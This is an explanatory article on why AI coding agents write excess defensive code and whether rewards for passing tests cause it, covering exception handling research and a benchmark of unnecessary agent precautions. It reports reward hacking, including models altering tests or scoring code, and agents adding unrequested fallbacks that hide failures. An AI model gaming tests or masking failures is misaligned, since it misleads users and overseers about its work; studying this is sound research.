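# Defensive code in AI-written software and rewards for passing tests

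## The complaint about AI-written error handling

AI coding agents use a large language model to read a software project, edit its files, run commands and check the results, often for hours without human intervention. Since at least 2025, programmers who use them have complained that the agents write too much defensive code, meaning code meant to prevent, catch or hide a possible failure. Some defensive code is warranted, such as code that lets a banking program cope with a dropped network connection. The programmers object to code that catches an error and then ignores it, returns a made-up value where data is missing, checks for conditions that cannot occur, or adds a layer nobody asked for. Many of them blame how AI companies train the models, particularly training that rewards them for writing code that passes tests.

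That explanation is plausible, but people repeat it far more often than they check it. Judging it requires some background on how programs fail, what tests can detect and how training uses the test results.

### How a program reports a failure

When an operation fails, a Python program raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless some code catches it. These lines add up a list of prices that arrive as text:

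```python
def read_price(text):
    return float(text)

def total(lines):
    result = 0
    for line in lines:
        result += read_price(line)
    return result

print(total(["4.50", "3.00", "n/a"]))
```

The first two prices convert into numbers, but the third does not, so Python's `float` function raises a `ValueError`. Neither `read_price` nor its caller, `total`, handles the exception, so Python halts the program and prints the offending text and the chain of calls that led to the failure. Whoever ran the program gets no total, but knows what went wrong and where.

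A `try`/`except` block stops the exception on its way up:

```python
def read_price(text):
    try:
        return float(text)
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0
```

With this version the program prints 7.5. The output does not show that a price is missing, and if the third item cost 400, the total is badly wrong. This is a swallowed exception, one that code catches but neither resolves nor passes on, so the code's callers do not know about the failure. The 0.0 is a silent fallback, a substitute value (or, in other cases, a simpler code path) that the program uses when something fails, without telling the caller or the user.

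`try`/`except` is not wrong in itself. If `total` caught the exception instead, it could continue with the other lines and report at the end that one price in three was unreadable, which may be what a shopkeeper wants. The right place to catch an exception depends on what the rest of the program and its users need to know, so reading one function in isolation is seldom enough to decide.

### Tests and the rewards that come from them

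A test is a short program that runs a piece of software on a known input and compares the outcome with the right answer. A test suite is a collection of them. For the price program, one test might be:

```python
def test_total():
    assert total(["4.50", "3.00"]) == 7.5
```

Both versions of `read_price` pass, because neither of these inputs triggers the failure. Only the first version would pass a test requiring `total` to raise a `ValueError` when it encounters "n/a". The two versions get different results only if somebody thought to include that test in the suite.

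In training, developers usually hide the tests that decide the score. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Each of its 1,000 repository tasks pairs a snapshot of a real software project with a request for a change. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and pass once the change is made. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after, and check that existing behavior still works. The agent reads the request but never sees the fail-to-pass tests, so it has to decide for itself what to check.

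Reinforcement learning turns such test results into changes in the model. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, set out a common version of the procedure. The model makes several attempts at the same task, sixteen in their main experiments. Each attempt ends in a patch, a set of edits to the project. The tests run, and a patch that passes scores 1 while a patch that fails scores 0. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's own score, and the difference is the attempt's advantage:

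$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

If four of the sixteen attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing attempt has −0.25. In the last step, the training program adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on training models to write tests, summarises this step. The cycle then starts again with new tasks.

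Dong and colleagues assign one advantage to each attempt and apply it to every token (roughly, every word fragment) the model generated, so a superfluous `except` clause in a passing patch gets the same push as the line that fixed the bug. Over many attempts these pushes cancel out, unless the clause appears more often in patches that pass than in patches that fail. The 1-or-0 score also gives every passing patch the same credit. Dong and colleagues point out that one solution may address the root cause with a focused change while another adds needless complexity or weakens validation.

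Not every developer scores this way. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes, because no attempt is above average. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with eight attempts per task and a one-in-ten chance of success on each, this would happen in 43% of groups. They therefore give partial credit: a patch that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, though the score falls to zero if any pass-to-pass test breaks. Training raised the model's success rate from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing projects. In the work logs they compared, the trained model was also better at covering the whole request and keeping existing behaviour intact. Programmers want these improvements, and any case against test-based rewards has to account for them. The suspicion is that the model also learns something unwanted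 from the same reward.

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure. Suppose a program that is meant to identify primes is tested only on 7, 10 and 97. A program that answers yes to 7 and 97 and no to everything else would pass every test, even though it contains no method for identifying primes.

Hidden tests make that trick hard, since the model cannot see which numbers to list, but they don't prevent every other kind of cheating. In November 2025, the US standards agency NIST relayed findings by the evaluation group METR that models had raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of the answer used for checking. Developers had hoped that running code would be a more reliable way to judge answers than the alternatives. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an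 influential reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes scoring answers to programming-competition problems against a suite of predefined test cases. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using a second neural network as the judge on reasoning tasks because they had observed that such judges were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

### The complaint as programmers first made it

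The best-known statement of the complaint is a joke that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, posted on X on 9 October 2025. He wrote that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". Karpathy (2025) added that exceptions are a normal part of life and of healthy software development, and invited readers to sign his "LLM welfare petition" for improved rewards in cases of exceptions. The post drew nearly 6,900 likes. A follow-up showed a picture of a Python function for dividing *a* by *b*, with excessive checks and warnings and a note that the division had "succeeded without known trauma".

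Some readers mistook the function for an example of the code agents normally write. In a Hacker News discussion (copied on the site frontpage), Karpathy explained that the code was an exaggeration to illustrate the point. He linked to the ChatGPT conversation it came from, where the chatbot introduced the function as satire. The satire is well observed. One commenter noticed that the function guards against a division by zero that an earlier check has already made impossible. This is a textbook redundant guard, meaning a check for a condition that the surrounding program already rules out. But the function can't show how often agents write such code when they aren't asked for satire.

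The commenters' own experiences are better evidence, though still anecdotal. One said they repeatedly had to remind Claude, Anthropic's model, to fail fast, meaning to stop visibly as soon as an assumption breaks. Another estimated that a tenth of their standing instructions to Claude told it not to handle exceptions silently. Two said that OpenAI's GPT models had the problem less or not at all. If they are right, rewarding passed tests can hardly produce the habit automatically, since more than one company used such rewards by then.

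The anecdotes conflict on that point. On 26 September 2025, two weeks before Karpathy's post, the software engineer Sean Goedecke listed OpenAI's Codex among the offenders, along with Claude Code and Copilot, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*. In his example, he was building a wiki and wanted a program to group its pages by topic. A natural tool for this is the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network by looking for sets of pages with many links among themselves and few to other pages. Goedecke wrote that an agent given this job will usually build the Louvain version and then add a simpler fallback in case it fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The user sees grouped pages either way, and may not know whether the Louvain method ran.

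Goedecke worried less about untidy code than about false results. In a finished product, he argued, fallbacks are an annoyance that a reviewer can remove before the change goes in. But people who use agents to try out a new idea typically do not read the code line by line. They run it, measure how well it does and judge the idea by the result. If a toy substitute produced some of the output, they are measuring the substitute rather than the idea. He had seen the same problem in programs that call an AI model and return a hard-coded reply when the call fails, and in programs that fetch data from an outside service and fill the gaps with placeholders.

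He suggested in one sentence that models learn during training to include fallbacks because code with them is more likely to succeed. He called this his "best guess" and allowed that the behaviour might instead come from hidden instructions in the products or from a deliberate choice by their makers. Karpathy was no more definite, and he opened his post by admitting that he did not know what the labs were doing to the models during reinforcement learning. He certainly knew the general method, because in a year-end review that Willison (2025) quoted, he described training on automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage of that year. But this does not mean he knew which rewards a given company used, or how they affected its model's error handling.

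Other programmers have said more flatly that because training penalizes crashes and failed tests, models have learned to write code such as a database lookup that returns 0 when the connection drops. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion was more careful, suggesting that swallowing an exception sometimes rescues a buggy program and rarely harms a correct one. The commenter called this idea "pure speculation" and added that models had probably also picked up the habit from code by human beginners.

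All of these writers, including Karpathy and Goedecke, inferred a cause from finished code, and none reports an experiment. Comparing the same model before and after training on tests, or under two different rewards, would give much stronger evidence than any number of examples. The examples do show that experienced users encountered the pattern often enough to write instructions against it.

At least one developer now acts on a related concern. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a grader that compares patches that have already passed their tests and checks for "unnecessary fallbacks", among other things. Xiaomi's researchers evidently think that passing the tests is not enough, but their use of this grader doesn't show whether the tests caused the fallbacks or merely failed to remove a habit the model already had.

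This complaint raises three questions. Is the code that programmers complain about unneeded, or does some of it guard against failures they have not yet seen? If it is unneeded, does the reward for passing tests cause it? Would a different reward produce better code, or would models only find another way to score well?

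## Swallowed exceptions, fallbacks, redundant checks and extra layers

The complaint about defensive code covers swallowed exceptions, silent fallbacks, redundant guards and needless indirection. An agent can put all four in one function, but they cause different problems, and each has a legitimate use that looks much the same in the code. People wrote code like this long before language models did, and software engineers have argued about it for decades.

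### Swallowed exceptions

Suppose an online shop stores each order in a database:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

`pass` is Python's instruction to do nothing. If the disk is full, `save_order` returns exactly as it would after a successful insert, and the program goes on to email the customer a confirmation of an order the shop doesn't have. The plain version is shorter:

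```python
def save_order(order):
    database.insert(order)
```

Now the failure stops the program before the email goes out. The first version discards the error message and stack trace, and it catches far more than its writer probably intended. `Exception` covers nearly every error in Python, including the one Python raises if somebody misspells `insert`, so the handler hides programming mistakes as well as errors caused by a full disk.

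Many programmers compromise by writing a line to the log, a file in which the program records events. That leaves a trace of the error, but the program still carries on to the email. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes how the distributed database HBase lost data in this way. When a section of a table grew too large, HBase deleted the section's entry from its index and then split the section in two. Once, the file system returned an error during the split. The handler logged "split failed" and did nothing else, so the old section was gone and the new ones did not exist. The developers fixed the bug by retrying the split. Such a line is also hard to find afterwards, because the failures that Yuan and colleagues reproduced produced a median of 824 log messages each.

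Retrying is also the commonest good reason to catch an exception and keep quiet about it, particularly where a program depends on a network:

```python
def fetch_rate(url):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return download(url)
        except ConnectionError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(1)
```

A connection that fails once often works a second later, so the function discards the first two failures. On the third, `raise` passes the exception to the caller. The handler catches only the kind of error that waiting might fix, so a misspelled function name would still stop the program at once.

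Even sensible retries cause problems when every layer of a system has its own. If three layers each try three times, a request that keeps failing is sent over the network 27 times while the user waits. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* gives the example of a file-transfer function that keeps trying for an hour, and argues that each layer should instead define its failure conditions clearly and be allowed to fail.

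### Silent fallbacks

Programmers often illustrate the complaint with a database lookup that returns 0 when it fails. In the online shop, it might look like this:

```python
def get_price(connection, item_id):
    try:
        rows = connection.query(
            "SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return rows[0]["price"]
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not read the price; using 0")
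        return 0
```

Suppose a customer orders a $40 kettle just as the database connection drops. The caller is the checkout code, which multiplies the price by the quantity and adds the result to the bill. It receives 0, which is a valid price because shops sometimes give things away. It would receive the same 0 for a free item, an item that doesn't exist or a query that names the wrong table, so it can't distinguish these cases from a dropped connection. The customer gets the kettle for free, and the shop finds out when someone reads the log or does the accounts.

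Suppose the table is actually called `products`, so the query always fails. An integration test, which runs several parts of a program together, might place an order and check that the confirmation page appears. That test would pass every time, even though the function never reads a price. A test would have to compare the bill with $40 to catch the bug.

Without the `try` block, the wrong table name produces an exception on the first run of either test, usually with the name of the missing table in the message. The dropped connection also produces an exception, which travels up to the checkout code. The order fails, and the customer sees an error page. The shop may lose a sale, which explains why somebody might add a fallback. But it doesn't ship a kettle for nothing, and the person who investigates starts from the actual fault.

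Returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", would do less harm than returning 0. Multiplying `None` by 2 raises an exception, although in the checkout code, some distance from the cause. A handler that returns 0 brings back the ambiguity of return values that double as error codes. Exceptions were added to programming languages partly to avoid that ambiguity, as Kery, Le Goues and Myers (2016) note in *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions*.

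A fallback can be right where a screen has to stay up. If the shop's product page can't read the price, it could print "price unavailable", which nobody would mistake for a price, and disable the Buy button. Customers could then still read the description. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from the WordPress app for Android. An error could arise deep in the program while it read text from an element on the screen, and the developers used fallback code to keep the app from crashing. When the researchers asked a language model to write the handler, one prompting method produced code that only raised the exception again. They counted that as a failure because the app needed to recover.

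### Redundant guards

The next function adds up the prices in an order:

```python
def order_total(order):
    if order is None:
        return 0
    if not hasattr(order, "lines"):
        return 0
    return sum(line.price for line in order.lines)
```

`hasattr` checks whether an object has a particular attribute. Suppose that only the checkout code calls `order_total`, and that it always passes an order it has just built, including its lines. Then neither check can ever find a problem, and the function's last line would be enough on its own.

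This program runs correctly, but the first check misleads the next programmer, who infers that orders are sometimes missing and either looks for the case or copies the check elsewhere. If a later bug does produce a missing order, the check becomes a silent fallback and the customer gets a bill for $0.

Khlebnikov and Lakos (2020) give an extreme example in *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation*. Their C++ function for finding the smallest number in a list surrounds a short loop with seven checks, two of which test whether the loop worked. They object to such recovery code because it runs only if the program contains a bug. Testers can seldom reach it, so it is especially likely to contain bugs of its own. All the function's callers also have to handle each new way it can fail.

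The same `if` statement is essential when the value comes from outside:

```python
quantity = int(request.form["quantity"])
if quantity < 1:
    raise ValueError("quantity must be at least 1")
```

A customer can type −3 into a web form however carefully the rest of the program is written, so the program has to check what was typed. Khlebnikov and Lakos call this check input validation, and they warn that mistaking it for a redundant guard is also dangerous. Programmers often write internal checks as assertions, which halt the program if a condition is false. Many systems let programmers turn assertions off once they trust the code. If an assertion is used to validate a web form, turning it off removes the validation. Internal defect reports at Bloomberg, where Khlebnikov and Lakos both worked, showed that this misuse was a frequent cause of major outages.

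### Needless indirection

Extra layers belong on the list more loosely, since they guard against future changes more than against failures. This code prints a price with a dollar sign:

```python
class PriceFormatter:
    def format(self, amount):
        return f"${amount:.2f}"

class PriceFormatterFactory:
    def create(self, style="default"):
        return PriceFormatter()

def format_price(amount, style="default"):
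    return PriceFormatterFactory().create(style).format(amount)
```

One function would do:

```python
def format_price(amount):
    return f"${amount:.2f}"
```

The longer version loses no data, but a reader has to visit three definitions to find one useful line. The `style` setting is also misleading, because it suggests a choice of styles but `create` ignores it.

If the shop starts selling in euros and yen, which have different rules for decimals, a separate formatter for each currency makes sense. A thin layer around a payment company's service can also be useful immediately, because it lets tests replace the real service with a fake that charges nobody. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, describes the general trade-off between fragmenting a program with too many calls to other routines and overcomplicating individual units with too few.

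### Defensive programming, contracts and failing fast

Meyer's article offers a method called design by contract as an alternative to defensive programming. Textbooks of the time recommended defensive programming, which meant protecting every part of a program with as many checks as possible, including checks that its callers had already made. The reasoning was that extra checks would at least do no harm if they didn't help.

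This advice has some merit. The writer of a library function can't inspect programs that don't exist yet, and a caller that obeys the rules today may break them after a later change. When a wrong answer would do great harm, one more comparison is a small burden. Norvell (2009), in the course slides *Specification of methods*, treats the decision as weighing one's confidence in the code and the harm an error would do against the burden of the check.

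Meyer replied that the extra checks do harm because they add complexity, which he considered the worst obstacle to reliable software. Every check is more code that can go wrong, so by the same logic it needs checks of its own. He proposed design by contract instead, which divides responsibility between a function and its caller. The function's declaration includes a precondition that the caller must satisfy and a postcondition that the function must then make true. In Meyer's example, a routine attaches a new node to a tree. The caller must supply a node that exists, and the routine must then make the current node the new node's parent and increase the count of children by one.

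Meyer's "absolute rule" is that a programmer may put the requirement that the node exists in the precondition or test for it with an `if` inside the routine, but never both. He made the choice on practical grounds, favouring whichever option gives the simplest overall design. Often only the caller has enough information to deal with the problem. For example, a general-purpose stack (a pile of items from which a program takes the top one) has no sensible way to handle a request for an item when it is empty, but the program using it may have several.

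Meyer was just as strict about what happens after a failure. One textbook for the programming language Ada contained a square-root routine that, when given a negative number, printed a message and then returned to its caller as if nothing had gone wrong. Meyer remarked that a typical use of square roots in Ada was computing missile trajectories. In his scheme, a routine that hits an exception may restore its data to a consistent state and try again, or restore its data and report failure to the caller. A routine that asks a user for a whole number, for instance, may let them try five times, after which it must fail. The routine may otherwise continue only if the exception was a false alarm, such as a signal that a user has resized a window.

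Meyer conceded that without a way to write contracts, defensive programming "may be the only reasonable approach". Widely used languages such as Python, Java and JavaScript have no built-in contracts of the kind he designed for his own language, Eiffel.

Failing fast requires no special syntax. In *Fail Fast*, Shore (2004) considers a function that reads the maximum number of database connections from a settings file. A common version returns 10 if the setting is missing. If someone makes a typo in the file during a minor upgrade, everything seems fine until customers start using the software and run into mysterious slowdowns, which may take days to trace. If the function instead raises an exception that names the missing setting and the file, the developer sees the problem immediately and fixes the typo in 30 seconds. Shore uses this difference in time to argue that the longer a program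 runs after something goes wrong, the further the symptom appears from the cause.

To keep such software from crashing in front of customers, Shore recommended a single exception handler at the outermost level of the program. In a desktop application, it would show an error message and offer to email technical support. In a program that processes a batch of jobs, it would alert an administrator and go on to the next job. He advised against catch-all handlers anywhere else, because they stop exceptions from reaching the outer one.

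A reader wrote to him about a subtler problem, which he published in *Fail Fast and User Interaction* (2005). If a settings file lacks six entries and the program stops at the first, the user has to go through six failures to find them all. The program can instead check the whole file and report all the missing entries together. This takes more error-handling code but still hides no errors.

Shutting down for too many kinds of error is a worse mistake. In HDFS, a distributed file system, each storage machine registers with a central server. The developers wanted a machine to shut down if it was running the wrong version of the software, but their handler caught every kind of error. When the central server had a brief glitch, every storage machine in the cluster shut down. Yuan and colleagues attribute 8% of the catastrophic failures they studied to handlers that aborted in this way.

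The disagreement is fairly narrow. Meyer did not object to detecting broken assumptions, and Eiffel checked preconditions at run time by default. Shore's method depends on assertions, though he put them only where Java or C# would not report the problem clearly by itself. *If you're going to fail, do it fast* (Duffy, 2014) describes a language that combined the two ideas by stating preconditions in a function's declaration and failing as soon as possible after detecting a bug. Neither Meyer nor Shore would accept `return 0` in the price lookup, and the textbook advice to add more checks doesn't require it either, since a programmer can check everything and still report every failure.

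### How people handle exceptions

Working programmers often ignore all of this advice. The best evidence of the consequences comes from Yuan and colleagues, who randomly sampled 198 severe failures reported by users of five systems that store or process data across many machines. Two people separately examined the bug report, developers' discussion, logs and fix for each failure. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost access or data.

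In 44 of those 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the program mishandled a non-fatal error that the system had signalled. Mishandling played a part in only a quarter of the less serious failures. A quarter of the catastrophic failures came from handlers that ignored the error or only logged it. One more came from a handler that contained little more than a "TODO" comment, and that failure took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

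In all but one case, the developers had anticipated the error and written code to check for it, but then handled it badly. A `try` block therefore shows that somebody thought about a failure, but not necessarily that the program can survive it. As Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, errors that programs handle correctly don't generate bug reports, so the study can't show how often a bad handler leads to disaster.

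Other researchers have counted handlers directly. Kery and colleagues analysed 12.3 million `catch` blocks (Java's equivalent of `except`) from nearly 8 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, excluding test code. The projects ranged from large open-source systems to students' homework. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (De Pádua and Shang, 2017) covers only 16 popular Java and C# projects, and traces which exceptions could reach each of 11,797 `catch` blocks. Some of the medians below are calculated from its project-by-project figures.

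| Pattern | Java code on GitHub | Median of 16 popular projects |
|---|---|---|
| Empty handler | 12.4% | about 9% |
| Handler that only prints or logs | at least 20% | about 10% |
| Handler for the most general type of exception | 26% of exceptions caught | 31.9% |
| Handler that returns null (Java's `None`) | not counted separately | about 7% |
| Handler for exceptions that cannot occur there | not measured | 28.0% |

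By this count, about a third of the handlers on GitHub either ignore the exception or only record it. There are good reasons for some of these, and because the GitHub data leave out comments, an "empty" block may contain an explanation. Kery and colleagues still thought it unlikely that good reasons accounted for so many.

The last row is the closest these studies come to measuring how often people write redundant guards. The figure may be too high because the analysis relied partly on documentation, which was possibly incomplete, to determine which exceptions could occur. Even so, people evidently write plenty of code for failures that can't happen.

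Tools and languages influence these habits. Kery and colleagues point out that Eclipse, a popular Java editor, filled in new handlers with code to print the error and a "TODO" comment, so some programmers may have left the default in place. In de Pádua and Shang's sample, the share of handlers that were general was at least 45.0% in every C# project and at most 33.8% in every Java project. They suggest this is because Java forces programmers to deal with certain exceptions explicitly, and Java editors propose the specific type. In *Exception Miner*, Souza, Alves and colleagues (2024) found 2,286 swallowed exceptions in the Java code of 11 projects that mix languages. Java had far more bad patterns in total than Python or TypeScript, but the totals don't adjust for how much code each language contributed, so they don't show which language's programmers are more careless.

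Tests offer limited protection against swallowed exceptions. *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior* found that only 13% of tests in 1,157 open-source Java projects exercised exceptions.

### Whether bad handlers predict bugs

An empty exception handler is a standard example of a code smell, a pattern that suggests a design problem without necessarily being a bug. In a 2018 study, De Pádua and Shang found that only some exception-handling smells had a statistically significant link to bugs discovered after release. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Exception Handling Practices and Post-Release Defects* (2021), a review of that study, reports strong links for handlers that only display or log the error and for handlers that catch the most general type of exception. Two other patterns, including logging an exception and then passing it on, had a link in only one of the projects. Files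 with longer handlers also had more bugs, and file length alone didn't explain this.

These are correlations, and code that deals with unreliable networks and disks probably has both more handlers and more bugs, however good the handlers are. The result for length counts against the idea that asking for more thorough error handling would fix the problem.

Ebert, Castor and Serebrenik (2015), in *An Exploratory Study on Exception Handling Bugs in Java Programs*, found few bugs caused by empty or overly general exception handlers. Of the 220 exception-handling bugs they identified from bug reports for Eclipse and the web server Tomcat, empty handlers caused two and overly general handlers caused three, although one version of Tomcat had more than 800 handlers for the most general exception types. Ten of the bug fixes in the study themselves used empty handlers. Far more of the bugs, 57, arose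 because nobody had handled an exception that needed handling. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) also lists missing exception handling among the defects in code from three small open models.

Bug reports are a biased source for comparing missing handlers with empty ones, so these numbers are weak evidence that programmers should worry more about the missing ones. An unhandled exception produces an error message that a user can paste into a report, while a swallowed one leaves a wrong result and no obvious cause. Ebert and colleagues found their bugs partly by searching for words such as "exception" and "catch", which someone who never saw an exception has little reason to use. In their survey of developers, 19 of the 113 who described exception-handling bugs they had fixed mentioned empty handlers.

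Yuan and colleagues, who blamed ignored errors for a quarter of catastrophic failures, may also have reached a different result because they studied different cases. They started with severe failures in distributed systems, where machines and networks fail routinely, and worked back to the cause. Ebert and colleagues looked at reports of every severity in two more conventional programs. Both results can be true if most empty handlers never matter but a few are in places where ignoring an error destroys data.

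Ebert and colleagues found comments in which developers justified an empty handler by saying the exception could never occur. That may well have been true when they wrote it, but a later change elsewhere in the program can make the exception possible, and the handler will then hide it.

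## When a precaution is unnecessary

Whether a precaution is needed depends on code elsewhere in the program, so a reader can't tell from the line alone. The check `if order is None` in the shop's `order_total` function is unnecessary if only the checkout code calls the function and it always passes an order. If other companies can also call the function, the same check protects against their mistakes.

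*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often coding agents take unnecessary precautions. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in a single fact, and that fact rules out the need for a certain precaution that may otherwise be sensible.

### Four responses to a risk

The benchmark's categories come from risk management. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) lists four ways to respond to a risk. An organisation can avoid the risk by making sure it doesn't occur, transfer some of the consequences to someone else (such as an insurer), mitigate it by making it less likely or less harmful, or accept it and only monitor it.

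In a coding task, the project's files or the user's instruction have often settled the response before the agent starts. Luo and colleagues adapt the four categories accordingly:

- **Avoid:** the project already rules the failure out, for instance because its type system excludes invalid input. Any guard against that failure is unnecessary.
- **Transfer:** somebody or something else handles the risk. If a service runs the full test suite on every proposed change, the agent doesn't need to run it too.
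- **Mitigate:** the user has said how much checking is enough, such as one run of one test file.
- **Accept:** the user has decided to live with the risk. An agent that has been told to delete a file shouldn't keep a backup or ask again.

The meaning of "avoid" has changed the most. NIST uses it for an action an organisation takes, which sometimes means losing an opportunity. In the benchmark, it means that the risk is already gone, so the agent has nothing left to do.

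The formal version starts with a risk $r$ and the evidence $e$, meaning the relevant statements of fact in the code or the instruction. The right response $T^{\star}$ is then

$$T^{\star}(r \mid e) = \begin{cases} \text{avoid}, & \text{if } e \models \neg\,\mathrm{occur}(r) \\ \text{transfer}, & \text{if } e \models \mathrm{owner}(r) \neq \mathcal{A} \\ \text{mitigate}, & \text{if } e \models \mathrm{bound}(r) = m^{\star} \\ \text{accept}, & \text{if } e \models \mathrm{accepted}(r) \end{cases}$$

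Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent, and $m^{\star}$ is the amount of protection the user asked for. The symbol $\models$ means "entails", so if the evidence is true, the statement after the symbol must also be true. The cases apply in order, so who owns a risk matters only if the failure can happen.

An action $a$ in a task $t$ is unnecessary exactly when

$$a \notin M(t) \;\land\; \exists r \in \mathcal{R}(t) : \mathrm{treat}(a, r) \land a \succ T^{\star}(r \mid e)$$

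$M(t)$ is the smallest set of actions enough to complete the task, including ordinary care such as one targeted test and a last look at the changes. $\mathcal{R}(t)$ is the set of risks in the task. The action must also treat one of these risks, by preventing, detecting or recovering from it, and must go beyond ($\succ$) the response that the evidence justifies. An unnecessary precaution is therefore one that the task doesn't need and that guards against a failure more than the evidence justifies.

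The benchmark's judge applies this definition by checking whether the action would become reasonable if the decisive fact were absent. If it would, the action counts against the agent. The judge labels extra caution "generic" if it is unrelated to the decisive fact, and generic caution doesn't affect the score, even when it is useless.

### One pair of tasks

One of the avoidance pairs uses fontTools, a Python library for working with font files. The agent has to modernise two expressions that count the ones in a binary number. One of them is in this line:

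```python
numsub = bin(o.subboxBitmap).count("1")
```

The old expression writes the number out as binary text and counts the "1" characters. The instruction asks for Python's built-in method `int.bit_count()` instead. Python added that method in version 3.10, as Astral's *bit-count (FURB161)* notes, so on an older version the new code raises an exception. A cautious agent might therefore write:

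```python
if hasattr(int, "bit_count"):
    numsub = o.subboxBitmap.bit_count()
else:
    numsub = bin(o.subboxBitmap).count("1")
```

In one version of the task, the project declares that it requires Python 3.10 or later, and nothing in it supports an older version, so the `else` branch can never run. For the other version, Luo and colleagues added a note to the file saying that a separate tool copies this code word for word and still runs on Python 3.8. With that note, the `else` branch would keep the tool working. The guard passes the counterfactual test, so it counts as unnecessary wherever the note is missing. A check of the Python version, tests written for the fallback and a release note about the fallback also count as unnecessary there.

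The tests are the same for both versions. They check that the old expressions are gone, that font data survives being written and read back, and that the library's own tests for these tables pass. The plain two-line replacement passes in both versions, even though it would break the other tool in the version with the note. An agent rewarded based on these tests would therefore have no reason to find out which version it was working on.

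### How the benchmark works

Luo and colleagues drew the situations from 18,922 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Several AI models flagged possible excesses, and two experts reviewed each one and kept 5,574 segments. These came from at most 29% of the sessions, though the screening may have missed some. The experts sorted the segments into 44 recurring situations, which the team used to build 200 task pairs in 50 open-source projects, 34 in Python and 16 in Go.

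Each project supplies one pair for each of the four responses. The decisive fact is in the project's files in 89 pairs and in a sentence of the instruction in the other 111. The fact is always given as a statement, such as "this is the final version", rather than an order like "do not add checks", so the agent has to draw the conclusion itself.

Four Claude models worked in Anthropic's Claude Code and four GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. Each model tried both versions of every pair three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the record of each run, using the right answer and four human-labelled examples. On 200 other runs that two people had labelled, it agreed with them 96.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

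GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the eight models under test, so its judgments might have been biased in its own favor. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 re-judge 3,200 of the runs. No model's rate changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

### What the agents did

| Model | Tasks completed | Unnecessary precautions, all pairs | Unnecessary precautions, avoidance pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
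| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 58.7% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3% | 17.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 21.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8% | 19.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 25.5% | 42.7% |

The two columns on precautions cover only runs in which the decisive fact was present. Across all models, agents took the unnecessary precaution in 24.2% of these runs. They took the same precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact, where it may have been justified. The agents therefore respond to evidence, but it eliminates only about half of the precautions.

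A low rate does not always show good judgement, because the benchmark has no penalty for leaving out a precaution that was needed. An agent that never took precautions would have a perfect rate of 0%. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate partly because it seldom takes precautions, doing so in only 30.0% of runs without the decisive fact. Haiku 4.5 responded most to the evidence, taking precautions in 51.3% of runs without the fact and 17.7% with it.

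Runs with an unnecessary precaution passed the tests 92.7% of the time, compared with about 94.5% for the other runs with the decisive fact (calculated from the reported averages). A test-based reward would reinforce the precaution only if runs that took it passed more often, and in these tasks they did not. This is only weak evidence about training, because the agents found most of the tasks easy and the figures pool models that differ in both skill and caution.

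Luo and colleagues call appropriate caution a capability independent of skill at the task. Their evidence is a rank correlation of 0.55 between a model's success rate and its rate of unnecessary precautions, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). With only eight models, even a fairly strong link could fail to reach significance, so this result can't establish that the two rates are unrelated. The more successful models tended to take more unnecessary precautions, which counts against the hope that the problem will disappear as models improve.

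To find out whether unnecessary precautions bother people, the researchers asked 20 developers, each with at least five years of professional experience, to rate 800 runs that had passed the tests. Half contained an unnecessary precaution. The developers didn't know which model had produced a run or what the judge had decided. On a scale from 1 to 5, their satisfaction averaged 2.58 for runs with an unnecessary precaution and 3.85 for the others. They would have accepted the work as it stood in 38% of cases with an unnecessary precaution and 78% of cases without one.

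These developers had an advantage over most reviewers, because every record they read included the fact that showed whether the precaution was necessary. A reviewer who doesn't know the project's minimum Python version might welcome the `hasattr` check.

### Guards in code and habits of work

The headline range of 11.2% to 58.7% is not a measure of defensive code. Much of it concerns how agents go about their work, and the four kinds of task gave very different results:

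| Response | Typical unnecessary action | Rate without the fact | Rate with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Guard, fallback or broad exception handler | 39.2% | 30.2% |
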